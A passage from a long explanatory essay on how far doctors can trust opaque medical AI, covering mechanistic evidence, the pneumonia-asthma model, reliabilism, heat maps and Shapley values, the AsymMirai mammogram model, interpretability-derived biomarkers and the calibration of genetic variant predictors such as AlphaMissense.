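Howick thinks these cases count against the thesis, because mothers died while doctors waited for an explanation. He also cites treatments that doctors accepted on comparative studies alone, such as deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's tremors.

His most instructive case is hormone replacement therapy, because the evidence for it met both of Russo and Williamson's demands and was still misleading. Researchers had compared 2,656 women who took estrogen with 3,437 who did not and followed them for at least ten years. The women on hormones seemed to die less often from every cause except cancer. Researchers also had a mechanism, since they thought estrogen lowered blood fats, widened blood vessels and made clots less likely. In 2002 a randomized trial found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women on the treatment. Some researchers still believe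 it protects the hearts of women in their fifties, but few of the trial's findings for older women are in doubt. There was a clue in the earlier data, where women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones can't prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

Howick uses the homicide clue to show that the early studies were weak by their own standards, but a reader can recognize it as a clue only by knowing that no mechanism links estrogen to murder. Knowledge of mechanisms can therefore help to expose a misleading correlation, even if it does little to prove that a correlation is causal.

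Williamson told Howick that he had misread the thesis. Williamson says it requires evidence that some mechanism exists, but not knowledge of the details, and that a randomized trial could itself supply this evidence. Howick answers that a good trial would then be enough, which was already his position. Illari (2011) reaches a similar compromise in *Mechanistic evidence*, arguing that the thesis is ambiguous and that only its weaker versions are worth keeping.

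The thesis concerns only causal claims, so the invented patient can accept even its strongest version and still believe her score. "About 34 in 1,000 women with this score will get breast cancer" is a prediction, and believing it requires no view about causes. She will ask for a mechanism only when her doctor proposes to do something about the risk, because "Tamoxifen will lower this woman's risk" is a causal claim.

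Howick thinks that reasoning from mechanisms usually leaves something out, though he does not want doctors to ignore them. Nobody knows every process that a swallowed drug sets off, and the body may respond in unexpected ways. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. He would accept a mechanism as evidence if the chain from treatment to benefit had no important gaps and the reasoning allowed for the complexity of the body and the role of chance. His example is radiotherapy for a large goiter, a swollen thyroid that presses on the windpipe. Doctors already knew that radiotherapy shrinks goiters and is generally safe, and that a smaller obstruction lets more air through. A trial then found that patients breathed better, as expected, and Howick wonders whether running it was even ethical.

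His conditions apply differently to each of the invented patient's options. Removing both breasts would prevent most breast cancers because it leaves little tissue in which a cancer could start. That reason is as simple as the one in the goiter case, and it holds whether or not anyone knows why she is at risk. MRI can also find a tumor whatever caused it, although finding it does not guarantee that she will live longer. Tamoxifen depends much more on the biology of the cancer she would otherwise get, and there are many steps between taking the pill and benefiting from it. Not knowing the cause therefore weakens the case for the drug more than the case for surgery. Doctors hold back from surgery because of the size of her risk and the harm of the operation.

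### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each factor a fixed weight. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) why the project nevertheless decided not to try the networks on patients.

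Another team on the project had trained a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Any doctor could see this was odd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

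The rule correctly predicted what would happen under existing care. But using it to decide admissions could have killed people, because it would have marked asthma patients as safe to send home, where they would have missed the care that had kept earlier patients alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those records contained the same pattern and reproducing it would have raised the model's accuracy score.

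The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they rejected the networks and used logistic regression because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up separate contributions from each factor and a few pairs of factors, so a doctor can see each contribution as a graph. They used the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The new model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and a random forest at 0.846. Like the earlier models, it assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease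 or a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s researchers had not noticed. A doctor could delete such a contribution or redraw its graph. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

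A mammogram model could mislead in a similar way. Tamoxifen makes breast tissue less dense and also prevents some cancers. If many women in the training data had taken it, a network might learn to give low scores to breasts that look treated. A low score would be right for a woman who stayed on the drug, but it could harm her if she took it as proof that she no longer needed the drug. No published evidence shows that this has happened with Allix5. But pneumonia researchers could spot the word "asthma" in a rule, and a network that works from pixels has no such labels to read. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that the network responds to, would not show why the tissue there looked as it did.

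Catching the asthma error required both a transparent model and somebody who knew that asthma is bad for people with pneumonia. If nobody knows what a pattern in breast tissue does, a readable model that uses it will be harder to correct than the pneumonia model was.

### Whether a reliable process is enough

People trust thermometers without knowing how they work, because thermometers are usually right. Reliabilism is the more general philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medical AI. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that if the program is reliable, staff have good reason to believe that a given dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

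They also argue that explanations are no substitute. If a second program explains how the first one reached its answer, a doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to follow.

Durán and Jongsma judge a program's reliability from the outside by considering whether developers have checked it against known answers, whether its results hold up when conditions change, how it has performed in earlier use, and what experts think of it. Allix5 does fairly well by these criteria. Clairity's validation and reproducibility tests cover the first two, and the FDA has reviewed the results, but the model still has only a short record in practice.

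A reliable risk score has to be well calibrated and able to separate women at higher risk from women at lower risk, and it has to do both among the women who use it. Being right most of the time isn't enough, because a program that told every woman she would stay free of breast cancer for five years would be right about 97% of the time and would be useless. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes a related objection. If a doctor and a model disagree, reliabilism seems to imply trusting whichever is more reliable, but that can depend on which patients are compared. A model might be more reliable than doctors across all patients but less reliable within one group. Clairity has not demonstrated acceptable calibration in the invented patient's age group, so a consistent reliabilist would hesitate over her score even without requiring an explanation.

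High accuracy alone does not satisfy reliabilists either. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that sorted about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an AUC of 0.95. When its makers assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still denies that a face alone could justify believing that someone is a criminal. His version of reliability includes scientific knowledge and expert practice as well as test results. Some knowledge of causes therefore still matters, because part of the problem with the face classifier is that nobody can credibly explain why criminals would have differently shaped mouths. The mammogram score is better supported, because it comes from the organ in which the cancer would grow and researchers already knew that dense tissue goes with higher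 risk.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable result justifies a belief, which they call "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. They describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction but weigh the harms differently. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents the current version of the theory, in which reliability gives a user "defeasible reasons" to use an output in a decision, meaning reasons that further information can overturn.

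The missing mechanism disadvantages the invented patient most here. Her doctor may accept that the score is a good reason to consider an MRI, and that other facts could overturn that reason. But without knowing what the score responds to, the doctor can't tell which facts those would be. Her lack of family history might be one, or the model might already have accounted for it. The carrier's doctor, by contrast, knows that a negative repeat test would overturn the original finding.

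Hatherley and colleagues go further and argue that patients may do better with a less accurate model that their doctors understand. A prediction helps only if someone acts on it, and people often reject algorithms even after seeing them perform well. Experts and users who find the algorithm opaque are especially likely to do so. A slightly less accurate model that doctors follow may therefore save more lives than a very accurate one they ignore. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that people also tend to trust automated systems too much. They suggest that transparency might offer some protection against this, but leave the question open.

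Hatherley and colleagues also report a more radical objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who regards the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as largely a myth. Rudin points to interpretable models that match the accuracy of opaque ones, including some that work on images. The pneumonia model fits this view, but its inputs were named factors such as age and temperature.

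The mammogram models that Arasu and colleagues compared ranked women by breast cancer risk only slightly better than a conventional calculator did. A clinic that chose the calculator would lose a little accuracy on average but regain the ability to catch a wrong entry. The choice could matter much more for the invented patient. With no family history, she might well come out near average on the calculator's questionnaire, and nobody would then offer her an MRI. She would miss the chance of an earlier diagnosis if the opaque model's 3.4% is right, as London would predict, but avoid unnecessary scans if it is wrong.

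Hatherley and colleagues show that a less accurate model could lead to better outcomes, but they cite no trial in which one did. They also note that there is little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI has benefited patients. Neither side can settle by argument which kind of model is better for patients.

### What aspirin had that the score lacks

London's comparison with aspirin leaves out a difference in the kind of evidence. Aspirin trials tested the treatment itself. People who were given aspirin had less pain than people who weren't, so doctors could know that it helped without knowing how. The validation of Allix5 showed that women with higher scores were more likely to develop cancer, but it didn't test whether a woman is better off if her doctor acts on her score.

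Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin keeps working the same way over time, whereas an algorithm may change with new data, or stay fixed while the world changes. In their example, a model learns that people who live near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. The factory closes, but the model continues to rate cancers there as serious, and some patients have surgery they don't need. Their doctors are unlikely to notice, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks just like one whom the surgery saved. They argue that only randomized trials can reveal such overtreatment.

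A doctor who wants to treat the invented patient now can try to combine two pieces of evidence. Women with scores like hers get breast cancer more often than average, at least when all ages are pooled. Tamoxifen prevents some breast cancers in women who were selected for trials by clinical risk factors. To conclude that tamoxifen will help her, the doctor has to assume that women with high image scores get the same kinds of cancer as women with high questionnaire scores. Knowing the mechanism behind her score could support or undermine that assumption. A trial that randomly assigned women with high image scores to tamoxifen or a placebo would make the assumption unnecessary.

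## Explanations produced after the prediction

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a second method produces after the prediction. A developer can add one without knowing how the model reached its score. For example, the hypothetical patient's report might include her mammogram with one area colored red. Her doctor would then have to work out what the red area means.

### How heat maps work

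The simplest heat maps show how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The computer calculates this with much the same arithmetic that trains the network, but leaves the weights unchanged. It then colors the pixels with the largest effects and lays the colors over the image. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses one of the network's late layers instead of the pixels and produces broader, smoother patches.

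If the map shows the upper part of the patient's left breast in red, the score is sensitive to that part of the image. The map doesn't show why, and the cause could be the tissue's brightness, its texture or a scratch on the detector. Her doctor can look at the area more closely but will probably see nothing unusual, because her mammogram is normal.

### How Shapley values work

Shapley values suit models with named inputs. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among members whose efforts depend on one another. A method called SHAP uses the same idea to divide the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction among that person's risk factors.

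Imagine a model with three inputs: dense breast tissue, asymmetry between the breasts, and a close relative with breast cancer. Half of women have dense tissue, half have asymmetry and a quarter have an affected relative, all independently. For a woman with no affected relative, the model predicts a risk of 0.6% if she has neither breast feature, 1.4% if she has only dense tissue, 1.0% if she has only asymmetry and 3.4% if she has both. An affected relative doubles each figure. Suppose the invented patient has both breast features and no affected relative, so her predicted risk is 3.4%.

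The calculation starts from the model's average prediction for women who share some of her characteristics, whatever their other characteristics are.

| Characteristics shared with her | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00% |
| Dense tissue | 3.00% |
| Asymmetry | 2.75% |
| No affected relative | 1.60% |
| Dense tissue, asymmetry | 4.25% |
| Dense tissue, no affected relative | 2.40% |
| Asymmetry, no affected relative | 2.20% |
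| All three | 3.40% |

The effect of dense tissue depends on which characteristics are already in the calculation. If it comes first, it raises the prediction from 2.00% to 3.00%, or by 1.00 point. If it comes last, it raises the prediction from 2.20% to 3.40%, or by 1.20 points. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order. For a factor i, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ ( s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

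Here n is the number of factors, S is any group of factors that leaves out i, s is the number of factors in that group, and v is the average prediction from the table. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With three factors, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains two factors, and 1/6 when S contains one. For dense tissue, this gives:

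1/3 × 1.00 + 1/6 × 1.50 + 1/6 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 1.20 = 1.12

The same calculation gives +0.89 for asymmetry and −0.61 for having no affected relative. The three contributions and the average of 2.00% add up to exactly 3.40%.

Three factors require eight averages, but 30 would require more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values. An image has no named factors. The software can treat patches of pixels as the team members instead, but the result is another heat map.

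### A description of the model

The 1.12 points correctly describe how this model behaves. But a drug that made her breasts less dense would not necessarily lower her risk by 1.12 points, because density may only accompany whatever causes the cancers. For a pneumonia network that had learned the misleading asthma pattern, the Shapley value for asthma would have been negative. That value would have described the network accurately, and it could have alerted a doctor who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

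The contributions also do not show whether the prediction is right. If a programming error doubled every output, every contribution would double too, and they would add up to 6.8% just as exactly.

### The case against

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, distinguish between interpretable and explainable AI. An interpretable model, such as the Gail model, uses a formula that a person can follow. In explainable AI, a black box makes the predictions and a second, simpler algorithm approximates it. The second algorithm is trained on the black box's outputs, not on what happened to patients, and its explanations may not reflect the real reasons for the predictions. Doctors who rely on it may gain what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding," the false impression that they know how the model works.

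Babic and colleagues also doubt that such explanations are stable. Changing a few pixels might produce a very different explanation for nearly the same image. And if a patient is harmed, investigators who start from an approximate explanation may look for the error in the wrong place. Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to ask for more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and they suggest letting users vary the inputs to see how the output changes. They do want interpretable models for some decisions, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, because fairness requires the criteria to be clear in advance.

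Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who disputes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, rejects post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her 2019 argument and replies to it. She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also says that heat maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking."

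Her argument works well against a second model that imitates the first. It works less well against the Shapley values above, which are exact. They are simpler than the model because they leave something out, but nothing in them is false. A reader could not tell from +1.12 and +0.89 that dense tissue and asymmetry together raise the prediction far more than the sum of what each does alone.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a different objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), which Hatherley and colleagues also discuss. The objection is that explaining a prediction does not justify it, so even a perfect account of how the model arrived at 3.4% would not show that the doctor should believe that figure.

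In a 2018 experiment cited by Hatherley and colleagues, some of these explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks. A doctor therefore can't take a sensible-looking heat map as a sign that the network has learned anything sensible. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton says in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that people choose among "the pretty pictures" according to what they hoped to see. In the same article, Regina Barzilay, one of the developers of Mirai, calls the black box problem "a myth," partly because many methods for interpreting results exist.

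### The case for approximations

Hatherley earlier argued, against London, that patients might do better with interpretable models. With Munch and Bjerring, he now defends explanations of opaque ones. They argue mainly that an explanation can be useful without reproducing what happened inside the model. Human experts often can't report accurately how they reached a judgment, but people rely on their explanations anyway. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are strictly false.

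Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations can help users predict how an output will change when the inputs change, which gives them a working understanding of the model. Explanations can also improve performance. In a study of lung lesions on chest X-rays, adding heat maps raised the accuracy of radiologists working with AI by 4.7 percentage points. Explanations can also help doctors justify a decision, especially alongside information about who built the system, what data it learned from and where it is known to fail. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can be biased or encourage overconfidence, as human explanations can. They suggest remedies such as showing several explanations or making doctors record their own judgment first.

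This is a good reply to the claim that approximations are worthless, but it helps the hypothetical patient less than it seems to. A radiologist who sees a heat map over a suspected lung lesion can look at that spot and judge whether a lesion is there. When a heat map marks an area of a normal mammogram, the tissue there looks healthy and the predicted cancer may not exist yet, so the doctor has nothing to check the map against until years later.

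The argument about justification has a similar weakness. If her doctor had to defend offering an MRI, the strongest evidence would be the validation study, including its poor results for women under 50, and a heat map would not make that evidence stronger. Of the three benefits, a working understanding is the most relevant to her. If the doctor could learn how the score responds to a tilted breast or a different machine, the doctor could more easily recognize a score that should be repeated.

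### AsymMirai, a model built to be understood

Rudin's alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start. She and colleagues at Duke University and elsewhere tried this by simplifying Mirai in *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024). They considered standard heat maps such as Grad-CAM unreliable, and these methods could not be used with Mirai's unusual design anyway.

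Researchers got their first clue to how Mirai makes its predictions when they wanted to run it on public datasets that had images of only one breast. They filled in the other side with a mirror image, and every score came out low. They then mirrored complete exams, so that the two breasts were identical, and the scores were low again, even when the image contained a lesion that needed attention. Mirai was evidently relying on differences between the breasts.

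AsymMirai uses only the differences between the left and right breasts. Like Mirai, it takes the four standard images and passes them through Mirai's first network, which turns each region of an image into a set of numbers. Mirai feeds these numbers into a second large network. AsymMirai instead subtracts the numbers for each region of the left breast from those for the matching region of the right breast. It finds the window with the largest difference in the view from above, does the same for the angled view, and averages the two results into a score. A radiologist can see both windows as red boxes on the mammogram. Unlike a post hoc heat map, the boxes mark the regions the model used to calculate the score.

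Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on screening mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta.

| AUC | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| One year, all women | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Five years, all women | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Five years, under 50 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Five years, Black women | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Five years, white women | 0.70 | 0.74 |

In five-year prediction, AsymMirai's loss of 0.05 is about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over chance. For women of the invented patient's age, the loss is almost zero, though neither model ranks them well and the confidence intervals are wide. The loss is largest for Black women. Both models rank them less accurately than they rank white women, and Donnelly and colleagues trace this to the network that the models share, because Black patients supplied less than 4% of its training data.

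The two models' scores correlated at about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half the variation in Mirai's scores. When the models disagree about a woman, nobody knows what else influenced Mirai's score.

The red boxes help most when the score is wrong. AsymMirai rated a 73-year-old woman as high-risk, but the box showed that poor positioning had distorted the comparison, and she did not develop cancer. Mirai also ranked her in the top fifth for risk, with no sign that anything was wrong. In another woman, one image left out a breast implant, which created a false asymmetry. Mirai correctly rated her as low-risk, while AsymMirai, the simpler model, gave her a moderate score, although a radiologist could have spotted the mistake.

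The boxes also showed whether AsymMirai picked nearly the same spot in consecutive exams. When it did, its three-year AUC rose to 0.92. That figure comes from only 183 women, and the researchers identified the cut-off for "nearly the same spot" in the same data. Most of these women had breasts that had hardly changed, and very few got cancer.

AsymMirai is less transparent than the Gail model. It shows where the breasts differ, but it compares numbers from a deep network, and nobody has translated those numbers into features such as density or texture. It also gives the same score for every time span from one to five years, and Donnelly and colleagues measured how well that score ranks women, not its calibration. The invented patient could learn from AsymMirai which part of her breast stood out, but not that her risk was 3.4%.

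Two later models, *VMRA-MaR* (2025) and *STA-Risk* (2025), track asymmetry across several years of mammograms. They report better predictions, but use larger networks that bring back much of the complexity AsymMirai had removed. *Mammo-FM* (2025) rebuilds AsymMirai on a network trained on mammograms together with radiologists' reports, to connect areas of the image with words.

### What Mirai's first network has learned

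Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, looked for patterns that recur across many women. They cut 72,268 mammograms from NYU Langone Health into small squares, ran them through Mirai's first network, and grouped the squares that the network represented similarly. They then tested which groups were associated with cancer within five years.

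Some of the groups associated with higher risk made biological sense, such as dense tissue and scattered specks of calcium. Others consisted mostly of skin markers or the tiny metal clips that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy. An image-based score could therefore already reflect past biopsies, which the Gail model takes as an input. A doctor who adjusted the image-based score for a past biopsy might count it twice.

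Jia and colleagues showed that Mirai's first network picks up clips, but they didn't establish how much clips affect Mirai's score, because they linked the groups to cancer with a new statistical model of their own rather than with the rest of Mirai. Both they and Donnelly and colleagues could study Mirai because its developers had released it. Outsiders can't do the same for Allix5 unless Clairity gives them access.

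### New markers from inside a model

Babic and colleagues make an exception for research, where an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis that scientists then test. If the tests confirm the hypothesis, doctors may gain a marker they can measure without the model.

The interpretability company Goodfire tried to explain the predictions of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Nine features accounted for most of the original network's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected chemical marks on the DNA to matter most.

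The researchers then built a simple formula from 11 measurements of fragment length, using data from 81 people. In 25 people from a separate study, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a formula based on the chemical marks. With so few people, the confidence intervals were very wide (0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79), so the second study only weakly supports fragment length as a marker. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. The network detects existing Alzheimer's, which is a different task from predicting it in healthy people.

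Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied the same technique on a much larger scale to abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and blood tests. They extracted 4,285 features from patients at one site and checked each against 141 diseases that appeared one to four years later. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 4,463 links remained. About 69% of these held up in a separate group of patients from the same site and 74% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 55% of the links from scans and reports held up. Many links were already known, such as the one between cirrhosis and later liver cancer, which suggests that the method finds real patterns. But a link that recurs at several sites is still a correlation, and some features turned out to represent tubes and drains.

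The most thoroughly tested marker is read from electrocardiograms (ECGs). In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ECGs from a Swedish region, linked to death certificates. They set aside 40% of the patients until the journal had provisionally accepted the paper. In that group, patients whose ECGs scored in the top 2.2% had a sudden death rate of 7.0% a year, compared with 4.6% among patients flagged by the standard ultrasound measure.

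A heat map highlighted part of the heartbeat but did not show what was wrong with it. The researchers therefore trained a second network to redraw a real patient's low-risk ECG in small steps so that the first network's risk estimate kept rising. Cardiologists already knew most of the resulting changes, but one was new to the researchers. In lead aVL, one of the 12 electrical views of the heart, a sharp downward stroke became slurred.

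The researchers could measure the slurring with a simple formula, without either network. The result predicted sudden death in Sweden and dangerous heart rhythms in a US health system, even after they accounted for standard ECG measurements. In a smaller group of patients from Taiwan, the association was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The same research team ran all these tests, though on new patients. A referee in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) was surprised that a single lead mattered so much. The team then trained models on one lead at a time, and these ranked patients almost as well as the full model. The warning signs are therefore probably spread across the heart, even though the visible one is clearest in aVL.

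The cause is still unconfirmed. Obermeyer and colleagues suspect fine scarring that scatters the electrical signal. MRI scans from a small number of patients fit this idea, but nobody has checked it with biopsies. High-risk patients who had defibrillators died less often than expected, but doctors had chosen who got one. No randomized trial has tested whether using the score to decide who gets a defibrillator saves lives. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist at Cedars-Sinai who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators (*AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*).

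Obermeyer agrees that nobody should get a defibrillator because of the score alone. He suggests using it to decide who needs more tests, in which case "you don't have to believe the AI at all." For his patients, a portable heart monitor may detect the dangerous rhythm before it kills them. There is no equivalent test for the invented patient. An MRI could find an existing tumor, but a clear scan would not show whether the 3.4% estimate was right.

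## Computer predictions in genetic testing for inherited cancer

Genetic laboratories also use computer scores that come without reasons, but since 2015 they have had written rules for how much such a score can count. Suppose a genetic test finds one changed letter in the invented patient's BRCA1 gene. The laboratory has to decide whether the change is harmful, like the variant the carrier inherited, or harmless. Often it can't tell, so it reports the change as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

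### Why so many results are uncertain

A change that cuts the BRCA1 protein short is usually easy to classify, because the shortened protein doesn't work. A missense variant, which replaces one amino acid in the chain that makes up the protein, is harder to classify because many replacements make no difference while others disable the protein.

Most missense variants are too rare to classify by checking whether people who have them get cancer more often. ClinVar, a public database of classifications, holds more than 4 million different variants, and 78% of them have an entry from only one laboratory (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026, *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*). Most of these variants have probably been found in only one person. About 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar are variants of uncertain significance, or VUS (Chen, Fayer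 and colleagues, 2026, *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*).

About a third of reports from tests that cover many genes include at least one variant of uncertain significance (VUS). The rate is higher among people whose ancestry is underrepresented in genetic research, because laboratories know less about which variants are common and harmless in those groups.

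The label "variant of uncertain significance" (VUS) covers every variant with a 10% to 90% probability of being disease-causing. This probability is different from the patient's own chance of getting cancer, since a variant can be almost certainly harmful even though many women who carry it never get cancer. When laboratories later reclassify a VUS, they move it toward "benign" in 75% to 95% of cases.

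### What AlphaMissense does

A variant-effect predictor is a program that uses the gene or protein sequence to estimate whether a variant is harmful. AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, builds on AlphaFold, the company's model for predicting the shape of proteins. It uses the amino acids around the changed one, the protein's predicted structure, and the versions of the protein found in other species. Its developers trained it mainly to separate variants that occur in human and primate populations, which are mostly harmless, from variants that nobody has observed. It gives a score between 0 and 1 to almost any missense variant in a human protein.

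A score of 0.9 for the invented patient's variant would suggest that the variant damages the protein, but not how. Even for a gene whose role in DNA repair is well understood, the laboratory could not tell from the score whether the protein folds badly, fails to attach to a partner, or has some other fault.

### The 2015 rules

Two US professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), published the standard rules for classifying genetic variants in 2015. The 28 criteria cover evidence such as how common the variant is in the population, whether it accompanies the disease in families, whether it appeared for the first time in an affected child, how the protein behaves in laboratory tests, and what computer programs predict. Evidence of harm can be supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. The laboratory combines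 the evidence and places the variant in one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign or benign.

The rules limited computer predictions to "supporting," the weakest grade. A laboratory had to consult several programs and could count their predictions, as a single piece of evidence, only if they agreed. Requiring agreement was less of a safeguard than it seemed, because many of the programs used the same underlying data.

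### Why a strong score is not enough

In *Modeling the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines as a Bayesian classification framework* (2018), Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues gave each grade of evidence a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence occurs with harmful variants than with harmless ones. They set "very strong" at 350 and made each lower grade the square root of the one above, so two pieces of moderate evidence count as much as one strong piece. A later version gives each grade points, so that laboratories can add points instead of multiplying ratios.

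To use a likelihood ratio, a laboratory needs a prior, the probability that the variant is harmful before it considers the evidence. Tavtigian and colleagues used 10%. The calculation is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 10% prior probability that a variant is pathogenic means odds of 1 to 9. Strong evidence has a likelihood ratio of 18.7, so the odds become 18.7 to 9. The probability is then 18.7 / (18.7 + 9), or about 68%, which is below the 90% required for the label "likely pathogenic".

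| Evidence of harm | Points | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% |

These constants are still current. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (Laner, 2026) gives the same ratios and puts "likely pathogenic" at 6 to 9 points and "pathogenic" at 10 or more. The point totals don't match every 2015 rule. For example, two strong pieces of evidence were enough for "pathogenic" in 2015, but they add up to only 8 points, which is 97% rather than the required 99%.

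Suppose a program gives the invented patient's variant a score that counts as strong evidence, worth 4 points. If nobody else in the population databases has the variant, its rarity adds one point, since laboratories now count this only as supporting evidence. The total is 5 points, or 81%, and the variant is still a VUS. To reach 6 points, the laboratory needs more evidence, such as a test of the protein or a family in which relatives with cancer also carry the variant.

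### Converting scores into evidence

The calculation assumes that a computer score can count as strong evidence, which the 2015 rules did not allow. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, tested whether it should. They took 11,834 missense variants that laboratories had classified as harmful or harmless, leaving out any they knew had been used to train the programs. For each score a program could give, they looked at variants with similar scores and calculated how much more common that score was among harmful variants than among harmless ones. To be cautious, they used the lower end of the confidence interval. They then checked the resulting cutoffs on 9,114 newer variants.

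Four of the 13 programs could provide strong evidence that a variant is harmful. For one of them, REVEL, a score of at least 0.932 is strong evidence, at least 0.773 is moderate and at least 0.644 is supporting. Scores between 0.290 and 0.644 are not evidence for or against harm.

Some developers' recommended cutoffs performed poorly. The recommended cutoff of 20 for CADD, one of the most widely used programs, flagged 65% of the rare variants in a general population database, even though a score of 20 was moderate evidence that a variant was harmless.

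Pejaver and colleagues estimated a prior of 4.41%, lower than Tavtigian's. A lower prior requires stronger evidence to reach the same classification, so they raised the ratio for "strong" evidence from 18.7 to 33.5. The resulting probability is 61%, still far below 90%. They also state that predictors alone cannot classify a variant.

Two of their rules protect against exaggerating the evidence. A laboratory must choose its program before seeing the scores, since otherwise it could try several and report the most alarming result. And if a variant lies in a part of the protein known to be critical, the points for its position and its computer score together cannot exceed 4. The score probably already reflects the position, so counting both in full would count the same fact twice. The invented patient's doctor faces the same problem when combining the patient's mammogram score with her family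 history, but has no rule for dealing with it.

Strong scores are also common enough that labeling variants harmful on a score alone would alarm many people. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people in rare-disease research. The median participant had one rare variant in a disease gene whose score counted as strong evidence of harm, and some had four.

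The new cutoffs have made only a modest difference in practice. In *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, Dubé, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied them to missense VUS from a children's hospital in Toronto, using eight programs including AlphaMissense. A median of 5% changed class. Some became likely pathogenic, but none became pathogenic. The tests were for conditions such as hearing loss and kidney disease, so the figure could differ for cancer genes.

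### Newer models and a revision of the rules

Developers now often supply the score conversion along with the model. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (2025) introduces a newer predictor and converts its scores into evidence grades using the 10% prior and the ratio of 350. It does the same for AlphaMissense and for ESM1b, a language model trained on protein sequences.

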